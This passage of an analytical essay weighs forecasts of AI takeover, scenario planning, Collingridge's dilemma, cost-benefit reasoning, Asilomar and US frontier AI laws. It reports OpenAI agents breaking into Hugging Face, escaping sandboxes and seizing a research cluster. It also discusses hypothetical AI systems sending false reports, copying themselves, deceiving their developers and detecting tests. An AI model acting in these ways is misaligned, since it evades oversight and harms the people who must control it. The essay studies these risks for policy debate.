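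Their forecasts then moved earlier again. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expected that in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The five-month figure is rough, because METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up was anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

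The scenario has therefore predicted the general direction of AI well, and its speed more accurately than seemed likely a year ago. It has been less accurate about particular events. Its chapter for mid-2026 has China merging its AI research and planning to steal OpenBrain's model. What actually happened in July 2026 was that OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face. In the story, the safety team doesn't find until January 2027 that a model might be able to hack into servers and copy itself if it escaped.

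A correct forecast of the pace of progress is also only slight evidence for the fatal ending. The authors could extend trends in computing power and test scores, but the ending depends on the goals very capable AIs would have, and there is no comparable trend for those.

### *AI 2040: Plan A*

In July 2026 Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published another long scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it calls "a recommendation, not a prediction". In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios reports that the plan calls for the major powers to agree to a verified slowdown, in which companies in several countries advance slowly instead of racing in secret. The companies would be open about everything except their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.

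Supporters of faster development criticised the plan, and Kokotajlo himself told Axios that it was worth recommending even though the audience probably wouldn't listen. Alexander called the plan a wish list in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

Details are more useful here than in a forecast. The group calls its method "scenario scrutiny", which Lawfare describes as testing a policy proposal by setting out thoroughly how it might work. If the authors can't explain how American inspectors would get into a Chinese data centre, readers can see a gap in the plan without estimating any probabilities. However, the authors also decide how both governments behave, which makes it easy for their plan to succeed. Letting critics write a version in which one side cheats would be a better test.

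### Losing to a chess program

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that an outcome can be predictable even when the steps leading to it aren't. An amateur playing Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, can't predict its moves. If she could, she would play as well as it does. But she can be almost certain that she will lose. They think people can likewise expect to lose to a superintelligence without knowing how it would beat them.

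This is a good answer to the claim that a warning is empty without a detailed story. Many outcomes are easier to predict than the steps that lead to them. For example, an ice cube in hot tea will melt, though nobody can predict where each molecule will go.

But the amateur knows much more about her game than anyone knows about a takeover. Chess programs have beaten people in a huge number of games, while no one has ever faced a superintelligence. Chess also guarantees a conflict, because Stockfish can win only if she loses. An AI might want things that people could easily let it have, or it might take little interest in people.

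Stockfish also starts with as many pieces as its opponent. A competent amateur, though far weaker, would beat it if she had a full set and it had only a king. People start with the power stations, the armies and the chip factories, so an AI would first have to gain enough resources for its greater ability to matter. Companies may give it some willingly, as the owners of the bottle factory did. The real world could also favour the AI more than chess does, because chess has fixed rules while people don't know everything that physics allows, and even Leahy, who knew explosives, was wrong about the bomb.

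The analogy therefore works if the AI is far more capable than people, wants something they would try to prevent, and starts with enough resources. These conditions overlap heavily with Carlsmith's. Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly leave out the individual moves, but they still have to show that the conditions are likely.

### Several stories instead of one

Scenario planning tests plans against stories about the future, without forecasting that any of the stories will come true. Herman Kahn developed the approach at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s to think about nuclear war, and planners at the oil company Shell, led by Pierre Wack, made it famous. In the early 1970s they gave managers several stories about the future of oil, including one in which producing countries restricted supply and the price jumped. When this happened in late 1973, Shell's managers had already thought about it.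 Much of the evidence for the method's success comes from the planners themselves, and nobody knows how Shell would have done without them.

Planners usually start with what is nearly certain, then build three or four scenarios around the most important uncertainties and ask how the current plan would do in each. The owners of the bottle factory could compare two precautions this way.

| Story | An engineer on site can cut the power | An outside accountant checks the stock and bills every week |
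|---|---|---|
| The system openly makes too many bottles | Works | Works, more slowly |
| It sends cheerful false reports | Nobody knows that it is time to cut the power | Probably finds the unsold bottles |
| It runs copies on rented computers | The copies keep going | May find the rental bills |
| The town depends on the factory too much to stop it | Nobody dares to use it | Finds the problem but can't solve it |

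The owners would learn that the power switch works in only one of the four stories, and that neither precaution would solve the problem in the last one. They wouldn't need to know which story was most likely, though they would need some idea if the accountant cost as much as a new production line.

Using several stories also makes it harder to mistake one of them for a prediction. *AI 2027* has two endings, but both follow from the same beginning and dates, so it is closer to a forecast that splits in two. *AI 2027* compares itself to the American military playing out a war over Taiwan, but military planners can play that war many times with different opening moves, without having to believe that any of the games will come true.

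Relying on a single story also makes it easier for sceptics to dismiss other risks. In a later talk, Nielsen argued that many people find a rogue AI implausible and then wrongly dismiss every existential risk from superintelligence, including the risk that people would use an obedient system to build terrible weapons. A set of stories that included both dangers would make that mistake harder. But planners still choose the stories, and they may leave out the ones in which their favourite plan fails. They also can't include a move that nobody has thought of, so four stories don't remove Nielsen's dilemma.

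## Is it reasonable to act early when nobody can say what will go wrong?

Acting early is reasonable when the step requires little sacrifice and people can undo it, because even a small chance of a very large loss can justify it. A step that requires a large sacrifice, such as halting AI development for years, is much harder to justify without some idea of what might go wrong and how likely it is.

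### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described why people often fail to steer a new technology. They can change it easily while it is young, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. They learn this only once it is in wide use. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his conclusion that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

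Croy (1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Today everybody knows about the pollution, but change is hard because whole cities depend on cars.

Collingridge advised people to make decisions whose mistakes are quick to find, do little damage and are easy to fix, because he didn't think better forecasts would solve the problem. He called such decisions "corrigible", the word AI researchers later used for an agent that accepts correction. The owners of the bottle factory would be following his advice if they rented their AI system by the month and kept a few people who could still run the line by hand.

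Croy objected that correctability costs money, and that people can't decide how much to spend on it without predicting something. In 1908 nobody could have set a budget for monitoring a kind of pollution that nobody expected. Croy proposed a weaker rule, that at least some of the options under development should be easy to correct. Collingridge's argument does need some prediction, but a rough one may be enough. The factory owners can see the value of keeping staff who know the machines without knowing which fault those staff will have to fix.

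Experience since 1980 has been less bleak than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points out that new technologies often cause familiar harms, such as smoke or waste, which governments already know how to regulate. Governments cut pollution from cars, though only after millions were on the road. In civil aviation and nuclear power, engineers built in several layers of protection, and a fairly small number of expert organisations run the systems. According to the article, technologies with broad and poorly defined capabilities will probably be harder to control, and that description fits AI agents fairly well. Regulating late also works only when the damage is gradual and reversible.

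### From "if" to "then"

Some critics think that people who try to act early end up worrying about imaginary problems. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) made this case about nanotechnology and human enhancement. He described arguments that begin with a remote possibility and end by treating it as inevitable. For example, if people could conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of murder. That question is legitimate, but people can drop the "if" and claim that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder.

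Nordmann also called ethical concern a scarce resource that people shouldn't waste on futures they have no reason to believe in. He preferred the response to global warming, in which people first made sure the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it, rather than asking for a code of ethics for life under water.

People arguing about AI takeover can easily confuse two claims. The first is that people could do little to stop a superintelligence that had decided to wipe them out. The second is that progress in AI is likely to produce such a superintelligence. In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, Agar (2016) says he thinks Nick Bostrom confused the two. Bostrom's thought experiments support the first claim, but only the second would be a reason to delay research.

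Nordmann's own examples show how hard it is to tell which futures deserve attention. He criticised Bostrom for arguing that people should take seriously the possibility of human-level AI by 2050. Given what AI could do by 2026, Bostrom was right. Nordmann also criticised the minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell words using brain signals. The devices had gone from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 in 2006, and according to the minutes, they might match natural speech by 2020. In 2023 researchers reported that implants had let two paralysed women communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of conversation, so the workshop was only somewhat too optimistic. Nordmann was right to doubt that such devices would read thoughts, since these implants decode the brain's attempts to speak.

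In a 2008 reply to Nordmann, the philosopher Rebecca Roache argued that if ethicists avoided speculation, scientific progress would lose ethical guidance and some of the most important ethical projects would become impossible. She considered speculation a side issue, because people should put their effort where it protects or produces the most value. A severe enough outcome can deserve preparation even if it is unlikely. Grunwald takes a position between the two. He accepts speculation about future technologies as long as people are clear about what kind of knowledge it rests on, but denies that it counts as applied ethics.

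### A break-even calculation

Roache's point can be put as a simple sum. Suppose a disaster has probability p and would cost L, and that early work costs C and removes a tenth of the risk. The work then prevents an expected loss of 0.1 × p × L, so it pays for itself when

p > C / (0.1 × L)

The table applies this to a research programme that costs $1 billion and to a delay in AI development that costs $1 trillion in lost benefits. For comparison, the world produces a little over $100 trillion of goods and services a year.

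| Loss if the disaster happens | The research pays if the probability is above | The delay pays if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 1% | Never pays |
| $10 trillion | 0.1% | Never pays |
| $100 trillion | 0.01% | 10% |
| $1,000 trillion | 0.001% | 1% |

The principle behind the table is that a bigger possible loss deserves attention at a lower probability. In *Big bang, low bar*, whose title is his slogan for this principle, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) used it against a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". He argued that the editors needed to be extremely sure such a large loss was unlikely before dismissing it, and that they hadn't assembled the expertise to know.

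Price accepts that nobody has statistics on AI disasters, but NASA also had few on space shuttle disasters. Its managers aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 flights, while its engineers thought the true figure was about one in 100. The engineers were much closer, since the crews died on two of the shuttle's 135 flights.

Agar appeared to reach the opposite conclusion. He compared AI research to a morning jog, which briefly raises the risk of a heart attack but is still worth it for most healthy people. He argued that people likewise shouldn't give up new cancer treatments for fear of a very improbable superintelligence. He was arguing against delay, the table's last column. He also wrote that people should take "reasonable steps" to reduce the risk, so he and Price disagree less than their titles suggest. His analogy leaves out that AI developers, unlike a jogger, would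 be risking everyone's lives.

Agar also opposed delay because he thought progress in AI would itself solve the problem of control. In 2015 the best electric car could travel 435 kilometres on one charge, and he correctly argued that people could safely expect more than 600, because battery designers only had to continue what they were doing. He also expected the first AI agents to be clumsy, so programmers would notice bad behaviour and rewrite the code responsible.

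The attack on Hugging Face partly supports him, since OpenAI stopped its agents and later reduced the behaviour. But a language model's behaviour comes from its training, so nobody can fix it by rewriting the offending lines of code. And agents weren't especially clumsy when they took control of a research cluster before the staff understood what was happening.

### Tiny probabilities and enormous losses

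The assumption that early work removes a tenth of the risk may be the weakest part of the calculation. If the work removes only a thousandth, every threshold in the table rises a hundredfold, and research to prevent a $100 trillion loss is worth its cost only if the chance of that loss is above 1%. People who don't know what will go wrong have little basis for estimating how much their work will help. It could even do harm, for example by giving developers false confidence. If it is as likely to add a tenth to the risk as to remove a tenth, its expected benefit is zero, however large the loss.

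The rule also gives strange results when the loss has no limit. Suppose a stranger demands your wallet and threatens to use magic powers to torture a trillion people if you refuse. You think he is almost certainly lying, but he can keep raising the number of victims until, under the rule, you should hand it over. Philosophers call this "Pascal's mugging".

The formula has several problems in such a case. Nobody can tell a probability of one in a billion from one in a trillion, yet the formula gives the first a thousand times the weight. There is usually an equally tiny chance of the opposite effect, such as the chance that halting AI would prevent an invention humanity needed to survive. The size of the loss may also depend on a moral choice about whether to count everyone who might ever live. If they are counted, the loss becomes so large that it can outweigh almost any harm to people alive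 now.

Price thinks this objection is irrelevant to AI, because experts give probabilities that are far from tiny. The median researcher in the AI Impacts survey said 5%, and at that probability the billion-dollar programme is worth its cost if the loss is above $200 billion. But Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) warn in *AI going rogue?* that such numbers make guesses look objective and precise.

Cheap research can be justified even when the numbers are very uncertain. If 5% is a hundred times too high, the research is still worth its cost for any possible loss above $20 trillion, which is less than a fifth of what the world produces in a year. The trillion-dollar delay would be worth its cost only for a loss above $20,000 trillion, well over a century of the world's output. Supporters of the delay therefore have to defend a probability, or count future generations, in a way that supporters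 of the research don't.

### The Asilomar precedent

Biologists once faced a similar decision. In 1972 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, joined the genes of a virus that might cause cancer to genes from a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other researchers soon learned to copy and mix the genes of any organism, a technique called recombinant DNA. Berg saw that the technique could cause an epidemic and called for a worldwide pause in the experiments.

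According to Nautilus, more than 100 scientists from over a dozen countries met in 1975 at Asilomar in California, where the AAAI panel on AI also met decades later. They agreed to continue the research but put the strictest limits on the most dangerous experiments. Laboratories doing those experiments needed airlocks and special ventilation, and had to genetically weaken their microbes so that they would die outside the lab. The US National Institutes of Health built on these terms in its safety guidelines.

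The scientists at Asilomar took precautions without having to predict which microbe would escape or what disease it would cause. The precautions were also easy to change, and the National Institutes of Health relaxed its guidelines within a few years as the work turned out to be safer than many had feared. Two prominent biochemists, including Liebe Cavalieri, had wanted a ban. Recombinant DNA has caused no disaster since then, but this doesn't show that the precautions prevented one, because the experiments may never have been very dangerous.

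The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Biologists worried mainly about a microbe leaving a laboratory, and they could put a physical barrier in its way. AI can do harm through ordinary use, outside any laboratory, and OpenAI's agents got out of the sandboxes meant to contain them. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that societies have generally been better at managing risks from scientific research than from technologies already in use.

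Asilomar was also easier because many of the biologists depended on government grants, so the National Institutes of Health could enforce its guidelines by threatening to withdraw funding. AI companies raise their own money and lose customers if they fall behind. Berg's pause held until the scientists met, but when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, the leading developers carried on.

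### Does takeover talk distract from present harms?

The break-even calculation includes only money, but early work on AI takeover might also use up attention, which Nordmann called scarce. Bareis and colleagues think this is already happening. They note that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction from AI to the European Parliament in September 2023. The Commission later appointed Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who gives such warnings, to chair a working group on its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction warning, helped to draft California's SB 1047.

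These examples show that people who warn about catastrophe can reach policymakers, but not that any present harm got less attention as a result. SB 1047 never became law, and Biden's 2023 order, which he signed amid the same warnings, was mostly about more familiar problems. Bareis and colleagues also credit the investor Marc Andreessen with helping to bring existential risk into American policy, although he is one of the best-known critics of such warnings.

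Their main study was a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. Almost none of them considered the chips, money and political conditions that AI development depends on. That is a useful criticism of the papers, but a review of academic papers can't measure how legislators or voters divide their attention.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading that AI threatens humanity makes individuals less concerned about its present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants, chosen at random, read five news headlines with short introductions about AI threatening humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control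 group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much impact each would have.

The table compares people who had read about threats to humanity with the control group.

| What people rated | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
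| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |

If frightening headlines distracted people, the last three rows should be negative. The only negative result was a fall of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran. The fall did not recur in the larger June experiment. In June, every group rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

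This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make people care less about bias or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, it also tells us little about institutions, because funding and regulators' attention could shift even if individuals' concerns didn't. A person can rate two dangers as serious without choosing between them, but a parliamentary committee with time for ten hearings a year has to drop one subject to take up another, even if all its members care about both.

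Price answers that regulators have to deal with both kinds of risk anyway, and should do so together. That is easiest with rules that help against many different dangers.

### Rules that don't name the disaster

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws of roughly this kind. Governor Newsom signed California's, SB 53, the year after he vetoed the broader SB 1047. The details below come from "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026) and "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI", which the law firm Morrison Foerster published in July.

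| Law | In force from | Main requirements for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar to the other two, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

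Incident reports help people find mistakes quickly, which is what Collingridge wanted, and audits check whether a company does what it promised. California also requires large developers to set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Similarly, a town can decide in advance to close its bridge when the river reaches a certain height, without predicting the storm. None of these rules depends on predicting how AI would take over, and all of them could also help against criminals who use AI for cyberattacks.

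They still depend on many assumptions about the future. Incident reporting relies on small failures coming before large ones and resembling them, so it would work badly for an AI system that behaved well until it was powerful enough not to have to. Somebody also has to notice the incident. A 72-hour deadline wouldn't have helped much in July 2026, when OpenAI needed more than a week to connect its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

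Legislators also have to decide what counts as an incident. Under California's law, a loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model counts if it undermines the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. This may be why Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said that American transparency laws would not have covered OpenAI's incidents. The legislators avoided predicting a particular disaster, but they still had to judge what a serious warning would look like, and they left out some of the clearest ones so far. They could fix this fairly easily by making companies report near misses too.

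New York's requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, on the assumption that the danger will come from the largest companies. That is reasonable while the most capable models are very expensive to train, but it leaves out a small firm that adapts a powerful model someone else has released. Audits depend on the auditor being able to recognise an unsafe system, which is difficult if a model can detect a test.

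Illinois's audits begin in 2028. *AI 2027* forecasts that by 2027, AI systems will be more useful to a company than the world's best human researchers. If the forecast is right, the first auditors will be examining companies whose AI systems already do most of the research.
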